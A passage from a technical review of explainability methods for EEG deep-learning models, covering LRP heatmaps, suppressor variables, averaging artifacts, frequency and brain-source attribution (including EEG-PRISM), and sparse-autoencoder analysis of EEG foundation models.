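With signals of 2 and 1 and noise of 3, the inputs are x₁ = 5, x₂ = −2 and x₃ = 3, and the output is 2. AttnLRP's rules give each bracket a relevance of 1. The first bracket passes 2.5 to x₁ and −1.5 to x₃, and the second passes −2 to x₂ and 3 to x₃. The noise input, x₃, therefore receives a total relevance of 1.5, although it contains no information about the class.

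Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, approximates the model by a linear one near the input, then applies the covariance correction to similar training examples. In this example, it reduces the score of x₃ to almost zero. PatternLocal also produced fewer false positives than other methods on artificial images designed to contain suppressors. PatternLocal needs enough training examples that resemble the one being explained, and these may be hard to find in EEG because recordings vary widely between people. The published tests used images and brain scans with artificial lesions.

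It is uncertain how much suppressors distort a typical EEG heatmap. The weight a model gives them depends on how strong the shared noise is compared with the signal, and it may be small in many recordings. But EEG electrodes share a lot of noise, so subtracting it can improve a model's predictions considerably.

### Averages that cancel or invent patterns

LRP produces 51,200 scores for each logit it explains in a four-second recording. The heartbeat detector had 800 logits, so explaining all of them would have produced around 40 million scores per recording. To save storage, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues explained only two logits for heartbeats and two for the moments between them. For all their tasks, they added up the scores over the test recordings, then over time or electrodes.

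What such a summary shows depends on the order of these steps. In the fist task, where the sign of a single logit gives the decision, suppose three of the electrodes receive these scores in two "right" and two "left" decisions (the numbers are invented, and the other electrodes supply the rest of each logit):

| | Right | Right | Left | Left | Average | Average of absolute values | Average after reversing the signs for "left" |
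|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode A | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Electrode B | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Electrode C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Electrode A consistently supports whichever side the model chooses, electrode B fluctuates without favouring either, and electrode C always pushes the model slightly towards "right". The plain average highlights C and leaves A blank, while the average of the absolute values ranks B first. Only the last column shows that A distinguishes the two decisions.

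Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues summed the signed scores over all test recordings and took absolute values afterwards, so an electrode whose scores cancel to zero, like electrode A, stays at zero. Real scores would rarely cancel completely, but partial cancellation may be one reason why their average map did only half as well as the individual maps in the removal test. When they ranked electrodes for individual recordings in that test, they accounted for the sign of each decision. Doing the same before averaging, or printing a separate map for each decision, would avoid the problem.

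Scores can also cancel when they are summed over time. If the relevance at an electrode swings evenly between 5 and −5 with each cycle of a rhythm, its sum over whole cycles is zero. An electrode with a steady relevance of 0.1 would look more important on a head map of these sums.

Averaging can also create patterns that are absent from the individual heatmaps. If relevance peaks after one second in half of the recordings and after three seconds in the other half, the average time course has two peaks, though each recording has only one. Similarly, if the model from one training run relies on the left side of the head and the model from another relies on the right, their average heatmap would suggest a model that uses both.

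Absolute values prevent cancellation but discard the difference between support and opposition. They also lose a benefit of signed averages, which can remove a simple suppressor when taken within one class. In the two-electrode example, the suppressor's relevance was −2 with one kind of noise and 2 with the other, so its signed average is 0. The informative electrode's scores of 3 and −1 average to 1, which equals the signal. With absolute values, both electrodes average 2, so the suppressor looks as important as the informative electrode.

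### The same map with opposite signs

When Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM repeatedly on the same task, different runs often gave nearly the same map with the colours reversed, so an electrode with positive relevance in one run had negative relevance in another. For the heartbeat task, this was the only difference between the runs. They concluded that the spatial structure of the decision process was stable, and interpreted the maps by the size of the relevance scores, ignoring their sign. They did not establish why the signs changed.

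One possible cause, which is an inference from how they made the maps, is the pooling of both decisions. Suppose P6, an electrode towards the back on the right, receives 2 whenever a model decides "high" and −2 whenever it decides "low", while Cz receives −1 and 1. The table shows the totals for two runs that use the electrodes in exactly the same way but lean towards different answers:

| | "High" decisions | "Low" decisions | Total for P6 | Total for Cz |
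|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 55 | 45 | 20 | −10 |
| Second run | 45 | 55 | −20 | 10 |

A small difference in how often each model predicts "high" is enough to reverse the entire map. In the heartbeat task, unequal counts cannot be the cause, because the team explained equal numbers of logits for heartbeats and other moments. Unequal logit sizes could have the same effect, for example if one run produced larger logits for heartbeats and another produced larger negative logits between heartbeats.

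The network's bias terms could also make heatmaps differ between training runs. One run might learn a bias of 1 and input contributions that average −1, while another learns the reverse. Their logits would be similar, but the relevance that reaches the electrodes would have opposite signs.

It is less likely that some runs learned the opposite relationship between the brain signal and the label. All the emotion models performed slightly better than chance on the same test people, and a model that learned the reverse meaning of its main cue should perform worse than chance unless other cues compensated.

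Separate maps for "high" and "low" decisions could test these explanations without new training. If pooling is the cause, the separate maps should have the same signs in every run. Without this check, readers of the published maps can tell which electrodes had large scores but not which answer they supported.

### Emotion maps without a known answer

For the heartbeat and fist tasks, researchers knew roughly which parts of the signal a good model should use. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues also tried LRP on a task where they knew much less about this. People sat in a swivel chair and watched virtual-reality scenes that ranged from dark and ghastly to serene. With a thumb on a touchpad, they continuously reported their arousal (how excited they felt) and their valence (how positive or negative the feeling was). The team labelled each second "high" if the rating was above that person's median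 and "low" otherwise.

They trained the models on 29 people, used 4 more to decide when to stop training, and tested on another 8. The models were only slightly better than guessing:

| Method | Arousal, balanced accuracy | Valence, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM, fine-tuned | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| LaBraM, from random weights | 55.6% | 54.7% |
| LaBraM, pretrained weights frozen | 54.5% | 52.0% |
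| Spatial filters and a linear classifier | 55.5% | 55.7% |

Pretraining made little difference, and the classical method did as well as LaBraM. Repeating the arousal experiment with five different splits of the participants gave similar results, between 54.9% and 55.9%. An earlier study reached about 60% for arousal, but it trained a separate model for each person and left out ambiguous moments.

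Such low accuracy limits what a map can show. A model that classified 10% of the recordings correctly and performed at chance on the rest would be right 55% of the time. The real models' decisions may not split so neatly, but a map averaged over all of them may mostly describe decisions made at chance level.

#### Two readings of the arousal map

The arousal maps repeatedly highlighted P6, which earlier research had linked to arousal. They also highlighted a cluster of central electrodes (C2, Cz, FC2 and CP2), usually with the opposite sign. This cluster lies over the sensorimotor cortex, where a slow voltage change called the readiness potential appears before a voluntary hand movement.

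Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected either the thumb movements people made to report their feelings or a readiness to move that accompanies arousal. They prefer the second explanation because the valence maps lack the central cluster, even though people reported valence with the same thumb.

The comparison with valence is helpful but not decisive. People may have moved their thumbs more often, or in a different direction, when their arousal changed. The valence models may also have relied more on other cues, in which case movement signals could be present in the recordings without appearing on the map. Body movement could also explain the cluster, since people in a swivel chair may turn more during exciting scenes, and the leg area of the motor cortex lies near Cz. Schaworonkow and Nikulin found the greatest mixture of rhythms at central electrodes, so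 the cluster may not reflect the cortex directly beneath it.

#### The unresolved valence map

The valence maps were just as consistent but harder to explain. They highlighted T7 and TP7 on the left side of the head and, less reliably, several electrodes at the back (PO7, O1, O2 and PO8). Only T7 matched earlier research on valence. Most of the highlighted electrodes are close to face and neck muscles, so the models may have relied on muscle activity. The team did not resolve whether they did.

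Even a firm finding of muscle activity would not show whether the model used a shortcut, because that depends on what the model is for. If people smile at pleasant scenes, facial muscle activity is a real sign of positive feeling. A device that only has to recognise emotion could reasonably use it, but it would be misleading in a study of how the brain produces emotion.

#### The test across runs

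Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues compared the maps from 15 arousal runs, five for each way of training, to check their impression that certain electrodes stood out. They scaled each map so that the absolute scores added up to 1, then tested whether each electrode's 15 scores tended to be higher than those of all the other electrodes. Fifteen electrodes passed after correction for multiple tests, including P6 and the whole central cluster. The median share of relevance was 4.3% for C2, 3.5% for P6 and 1.4% for the other electrodes.

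This is good evidence that training on these data tends to produce maps with high scores at these electrodes. Because the test used absolute values, it does not confirm that P6 and the central cluster oppose each other, as the team acknowledges. The list of 15 electrodes is broader than the original description and includes TP7, which also appears in the valence maps, and T8 and TP8 on the right side of the head, where muscle activity is again a possible source.

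The 15 runs also used the same people for training and the same eight for testing, so they are not independent experiments, and a quirk of this group could appear in every run. Agreement between the runs does not prove that the models learned the pattern either, because large voltages alone can produce high scores.

The team presents the central cluster as a candidate hypothesis, which is reasonable because a hypothesis can come from weak evidence as long as a separate experiment tests it. The experiment could record thumb and body movements, or let people watch without moving and rate the scenes afterwards. If the central cluster still predicted arousal in new people, the readiness explanation would be much stronger. Sensorimotor electrodes had appeared in earlier arousal studies, but according to Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues, nobody had studied the connection directly.

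### Checking each map before reading it

Cui and colleagues recommend three steps for explaining a single EEG recording, starting with choosing a method that passes a test. In their experiments on small convolutional networks, LRP, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better than random scores, while plain gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly did not.

The second step is to make the map readable. One network classified a driver as drowsy with very high confidence, and the recording contained clear bursts of alpha activity, a known sign of drowsiness. But the raw heatmap was too noisy for Cui and colleagues to see any meaningful pattern. After they removed all scores below a threshold and averaged the rest over five neighbouring time points, the alpha bursts stood out at four electrodes.

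The researchers set the cleaning threshold by hand, so they could stop adjusting it when the map looks right. The third step guards against this by printing test results below every map. In the drowsiness example, removing the highlighted parts of the signal lowered the probability of "drowsy" from 1.0 to 0.28. Those parts made up 28% of the recording, so removing an equal amount at random would have been a useful comparison.

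Another example shows why each map needs its own test. Two networks misclassified the same recording, and their heatmaps looked similar. Removing the 7% of the data highlighted in the first network's map lowered the probability of that network's answer from 0.5 to 0. The second network's map put the most relevance on electrode CP3, but removing CP3 raised the probability of its answer from 0.6 to 0.98. The pictures alone gave no reason to trust one map more than the other, and Cui and colleagues could not explain why the second map failed.

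Cui and colleagues also warn against treating all artifacts alike. In a spelling task, a network used blinks to detect when the computer had chosen the right letter, perhaps because people relaxed after staring at the screen. They would remove those blinks. In the driving data, rapid blinks are a real sign of being awake, and removing them lowered accuracy for one driver by about 30 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues give another example of a wrong cue, in models that detect imagined movement from involuntary muscle tensing.

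Comparing a heatmap with an independent analysis of the same recordings can also make the heatmap easier to interpret. In *Inferring Arm Movement Direction from EEG Signals Using Explainable Deep Learning*, Fraternali, Magosso and Borra (2026) trained a small network to tell which of five targets a person was about to reach for. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Relevance was highest while people prepared to move, at electrodes towards the back of the head. A separate analysis of how alpha and beta power changed during the task supported this reading. The researchers also analysed the return movement as a control. They had removed eye-movement signals beforehand, because people looked at the target before reaching for it.

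Readers still have to interpret the heatmap themselves, and their judgement may be biased. Wilming and colleagues describe a pathologist who looks for familiar structures in a heatmap of a tissue sample and ignores unfamiliar ones, so the map reinforces what the pathologist already believed. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues acknowledge that their own visual reading is open to subjective bias. Neither they nor Cui and colleagues tested whether EEG specialists agree on what a map means when they interpret it independently.

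## Translating EEG relevance into frequencies and brain sources

Neurologists describe EEG by rhythm and location, such as theta activity over the left temporal lobe. LRP instead scores individual voltages, such as the one at electrode T7 after 1.34 seconds. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small network that distinguishes waves of about 1 hertz from waves of about 4 hertz. Scoring each time point produced a heatmap with regularly spaced peaks that did little to explain the network, while scoring each frequency made only 1 hertz or 4 hertz stand out. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues call this switch from time points to frequencies a promising next step for explaining EEG foundation models. The switch does not require retraining the model.

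### Adding one more linear layer

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) adds two layers in front of a trained network. The first converts the recording x into a more readable description z, and the second converts z back into x. The network still receives the same voltages, so its output does not change, but LRP can continue one layer further and assign relevance to z.

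The layer that converts z back into x is linear:

x = Wz, or for a single voltage, x_j = Σ_i W_ji z_i

Its weights are fixed and it has no bias, so the basic LRP rule applies. If voltage x_j has relevance R_j, component z_i receives

R(z_i) = Σ_j (W_ji z_i / x_j) · R_j = z_i · Σ_j W_ji · (R_j / x_j)

The total stays the same because the contributions to each voltage add up to that voltage.

Suppose an electrode records 3 and then 1, and a network subtracts the second value from the first. The output is 2, and LRP-0 assigns the two samples relevance of 3 and −1. The signal can also be described as a mean of 2 and a swing of 1 that raises the first sample and lowers the second (3 = 2 + 1 and 1 = 2 − 1). Dividing each sample's relevance by its value (R_j/x_j) gives 1 and −1, so the mean receives 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 and the swing receives 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. These new scores correctly show that the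 network responds only to the change between the samples, which is hard to see from the original scores.

Dividing by x_j causes errors when a voltage is close to zero. If the electrode records 2 and then 0, the mean and the swing are both 1, and the output is still 2. The second sample's relevance and voltage are both zero, so its ratio is 0/0, which Vielhaben and colleagues define as zero. The mean and the swing then each receive a relevance of 1, although the network ignores the mean.

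Users can avoid dividing R_j by x_j with rules such as LRP-0, the ε-rule and the γ-rule, which give each input a relevance of x_j times some factor. That factor is the ratio R_j/x_j, and LXT's gradient version computes it before multiplying by the input. In the example, the factor for the second sample is −1, which gives the correct result of 0 and 2.

The w²-rule, which Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used for LaBraM's input layer, has no such factor, and the ratio can become infinite when a voltage is zero. Translating their heatmaps this way would first require a different rule for that layer.

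### Why frequencies are the easy case

The Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of waves with different frequencies. If w_k(n) is the value of wave k at sample n, then x_n = Σ_k w_k(n), and frequency k receives

R_k = Σ_n (w_k(n) / x_n) · R_n

Four seconds of EEG at 200 samples per second can be written as a sum of waves whose frequencies are 0.25 hertz apart. Only one set of these waves adds up to a given signal, so the translation involves no guesswork. Kechris and colleagues extend Integrated Gradients to any transform that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. *CENDRe* (2026), a method for extracting concepts from time-series models, uses two transforms that show frequencies over time but leaves out the continuous wavelet transform because it lacks an exact inverse.

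Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects which of four frequencies an artificial signal contains. On average, the correct frequencies received 94% of the positive relevance with little noise and 80% with strong noise. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients did equally well, because the network was almost linear. Dividing the signal into short windows shows when each frequency matters, but using windows a tenth as long as the signal reduced the correct frequencies' share from 94% to 36%, because windows that short cannot separate similar frequencies.

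Frequency maps can reveal shortcuts that are hard to see in heatmaps over time. In one experiment, researchers added noise to every spoken "zero" in a set of recorded digits and trained a network on the set. The network classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. Its heatmap over time differed from a normal network's mainly in the silence before and after the word. Its frequency map showed most of the relevance below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

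Frequency maps for a heartbeat classifier with 95.3% accuracy showed the highest relevance at frequency zero, which is the signal's mean, for 44% of the test recordings. This suggests that the classifier used the mean as a shortcut, although it had seemed to rely on the main peak of the heartbeat. The heatmaps are the only evidence of this shortcut.

Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, measure the importance of each rhythm without using relevance, by altering the rhythm in the recording and observing the model's output. However, some rhythms are much stronger than others, and removing a stronger rhythm changes the recording more, so a larger effect on the output may reflect only that larger change. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, found that removing the range from 8 to 12 hertz from three EEG datasets changed the recordings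 3.4 to 8.3 times as much as removing the equally wide range from 30 to 34 hertz.

### Why brain sources are the hard case

For brain sources, W describes how strongly activity at each place in the brain affects each electrode. Researchers can calculate it from a model of the head. Finding z, the activity itself, is difficult because a few dozen voltages cannot determine the activity of thousands of sources. An inverse method estimates z by adding an assumption about what brain activity usually looks like.

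Suppose one electrode picks up two sources equally and records 4, with a relevance of 4. The relevance of each source then depends on the assumption:

| Assumption | Estimated activity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Activity is spread out | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Only the first source is active | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| The second source opposes the first | (5, −1) | (5, −1) |

All three estimates fit the recorded voltage and conserve relevance, so neither check can identify the right one.

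In August 2026, Shama and colleagues applied the formula to both frequencies and sources in a method called EEG-PRISM. They estimate activity at about 5,500 places in a template brain with sLORETA, an inverse method that favours smooth, spread-out activity. They also prove that the error in the relevance is at most proportional to the error in the estimated activity. This guarantee can be weak. In the example, if the true activity is (4, 0) and the estimate is (2, 2), the bound allows a relevance error of 4, as large as the total relevance.

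sLORETA also rescales its estimates by their expected variability. Multiplying them by W therefore does not give back the recorded voltages, and the relevance of the sources may not add up to the logit.

### Testing EEG-PRISM on simulated signals

Shama and colleagues simulated 400 recordings from 32 electrodes. Each contained a rhythm in one of four frequency bands, which determined the class, from a randomly chosen place in the brain. They trained five networks to identify the band, and all were at least 99.5% accurate. They then checked whether the band with the most positive relevance was the planted one, and whether the centre of the most relevant sources lay in the correct one of five brain regions. These are the results for LaBraM:

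| | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct frequency band | 96.0% | 97.2% | 100% | 25% |
| Correct brain region | 69.2% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 20% |

The 69.2% was the highest location score across all the networks and methods. The average distance from the true source was about 3 centimetres. The hand and face areas of the motor cortex are only a few centimetres apart, so an error of this size could place a source in the wrong area.

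Shama and colleagues could not find a stable LRP implementation for Transformer-based foundation models, so none of their results for those models comes from LRP. They tested LRP only on two smaller networks. It always identified the right frequency band, and it identified the right brain region 61% of the time on one network and 66% on the other. Two other teams, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues and Širca and colleagues, ran AttnLRP on the foundation model LaBraM. EEG-PRISM's formula could translate their scores if the input rule allows it, but neither team tried this.

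The simulation also does not show how much the relevance scores contributed to the result. The formula multiplies each source's estimated activity by the model's sensitivity to it, so a strongly active source tends to score highly whatever the model has learned. Because each recording contained only one planted rhythm from one place, a plain frequency spectrum might have been enough to identify the band, and sLORETA alone might have located the source. Shama and colleagues do not report a comparison with either method.

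### Seizures and autism

The team then used recordings from 124 people whose seizures began in one part of the brain. The networks distinguished seizures from other activity in two-second windows with 86% to 88% accuracy. Relevance, computed with Integrated Gradients, was highest in the delta and theta bands. Clinicians had noted theta abnormalities in 43% of the patients and delta in 35%, but alpha and beta in only about 12% each. This agreement is encouraging, but slow rhythms also tend to have the largest voltages, which raises their relevance. The recordings contained almost no gamma activity because the team had filtered out everything above 30 hertz.

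The study estimated where each seizure began by taking the region with the highest relevance in its first 30 seconds. This matched the starting region in the clinical notes about half the time. Guessing randomly among the five regions would be right 20% of the time, but always choosing the back of the right hemisphere would be right for 36% of patients, because seizures began there in 45 of the 124. Shama and colleagues compare their result with methods trained specifically to locate seizures, which perform similarly, but not with sLORETA alone. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error in the explanation, because the networks only had to detect a seizure, and the clearest evidence may be in a region it has spread to.

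The autism analysis is more exploratory. The five networks used resting EEG to classify 87 autistic people and 90 others, and LaBraM did best, with 66% correct. The team mapped relevance only for people the model had classified correctly, but at this accuracy many of those classifications may have been correct by chance, as with the emotion models.

Delta activity received more relevance in the autistic group, and alpha activity received more in the comparison group. Both groups had high relevance at the front of the brain, and the differences between them were mainly in the temporal lobes. Shama and colleagues present these results as consistent with earlier research, but they also describe that research as mixed, with some evidence pointing to gamma activity instead. When earlier findings vary this much, many different maps would look plausible. The team did not test whether removing the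 highlighted activity changed the model's decisions.

### Noise and signals from outside the brain

An exact source map could solve the problem of suppressor variables, at least in simple cases. In the earlier two-electrode example, with a signal of 1 and noise of 2, the electrodes received relevance of 3 and −2. If W correctly describes how the signal and the noise reach the electrodes, the signal receives 1 × 1 = 1 and the noise 2 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the map shows only the signal.

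This depends on an accurate W. If W contains 0.8 instead of 1 for the effect of the noise on the first electrode, the estimated signal becomes 1.4. The signal then receives a relevance of 1.4 and the noise −0.4. A W computed from a template head will contain many such errors because people's heads differ.

EEG-PRISM is also limited because it includes only sources inside the brain, so the inverse method attributes signals from the eyes, heart or muscles to brain activity. A blink would probably appear at the front of the brain. In the fist task, such a map would assign the relevance near the eyes to the brain even if it came from eye movements.

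Frequency maps also do not reliably show whether the model is following a person's gaze or subtracting blinks, because both could appear as low-frequency relevance near the eyes.

Independent component analysis may be more useful here. It splits a recording into statistically independent components, often including one for blinks, and the split can be reversed if there are as many components as electrodes. Kechris and colleagues used it to explain a network that detects seizures. For the fist task, it could give eye movements their own relevance score, although a person would still have to identify the eye component.

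### Concepts inside the model

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to describe a model in familiar terms. They translate its internal activity instead of its input. A layer can represent many more properties than it has numbers by combining those numbers in different ways, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder learns a larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any token, and reconstructs the layer's activity a from them:

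a ≈ W_dec z + b

LaBraM represents each token with 200 numbers, so an autoencoder eight times that size has 1,600 features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which 64 of these are active at once. Because the reconstruction is linear, LRP could also assign relevance to these features, and the rest of the relevance would go to the bias b and the reconstruction error. The team instead looked for features linked to known concepts such as age, medication and abnormal EEG.

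They fine-tuned LaBraM, REVE and SleepFM (which was pretrained on sleep recordings) to detect abnormal EEG in data from 3,036 people. Replacing a layer's activity with its reconstruction hardly affected performance. AUROC, the probability that a model ranks an abnormal recording above a normal one, fell by at most 0.017.

The team then tried to remove one concept at a time by replacing the values of the features most closely linked to it with another group's average. In SleepFM's later layers, they could remove information about age and keep most of the information about abnormality. In LaBraM's fourth layer, removing age also destroyed the information about abnormality, which they call a "wrecking-ball" effect. Someone checking whether LaBraM mistakes signs of age for disease could not separate the two in that layer.

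To connect these features to rhythms, the researchers trained a small network to predict a token's frequency spectrum from its internal vector. The network recovered the strength of each frequency fairly well but not the timing of the waves, so it cannot reproduce the shape of an epileptic spike. In one abnormal recording, they set 164 of SleepFM's features to their average in normal recordings. The predicted delta and theta activity fell and the alpha peak returned. This shift is unsurprising because the new values came from normal recordings. The team also says the method "verifies rather than discovers", because researchers must name the concepts in advance.

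Similar results for sleep look physiologically sensible. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026), the direction for slow waves closely matches the one for deep sleep (similarity 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1). Sleep specialists use slow waves to define deep sleep, so the match confirms only that the model represents a known relationship.

Finding a feature that responds to a rhythm is easier than naming what the feature represents. Cao and colleagues trained autoencoders on two EEG models, REVE and CBraMod, and one image model, using three datasets and three depths in each network. At first, the change in how often features were active was 7.33 times as large when they removed alpha activity as when they removed the 30-to-34-hertz range. They then weakened the stronger edit so that both changed each recording equally, and the ratio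 fell to 1.42. By model, it was 1.81 for REVE, 1.41 for CBraMod and 1.02 for the image model.

Some sensitivity to alpha therefore remained in the EEG models, although alpha was compared with only one other frequency range. The features that responded most selectively to alpha removal had an average correlation of only −0.07 with alpha power in unaltered recordings. Some became more active as alpha power increased and others became less active, so calling them all "alpha features" would be wrong.
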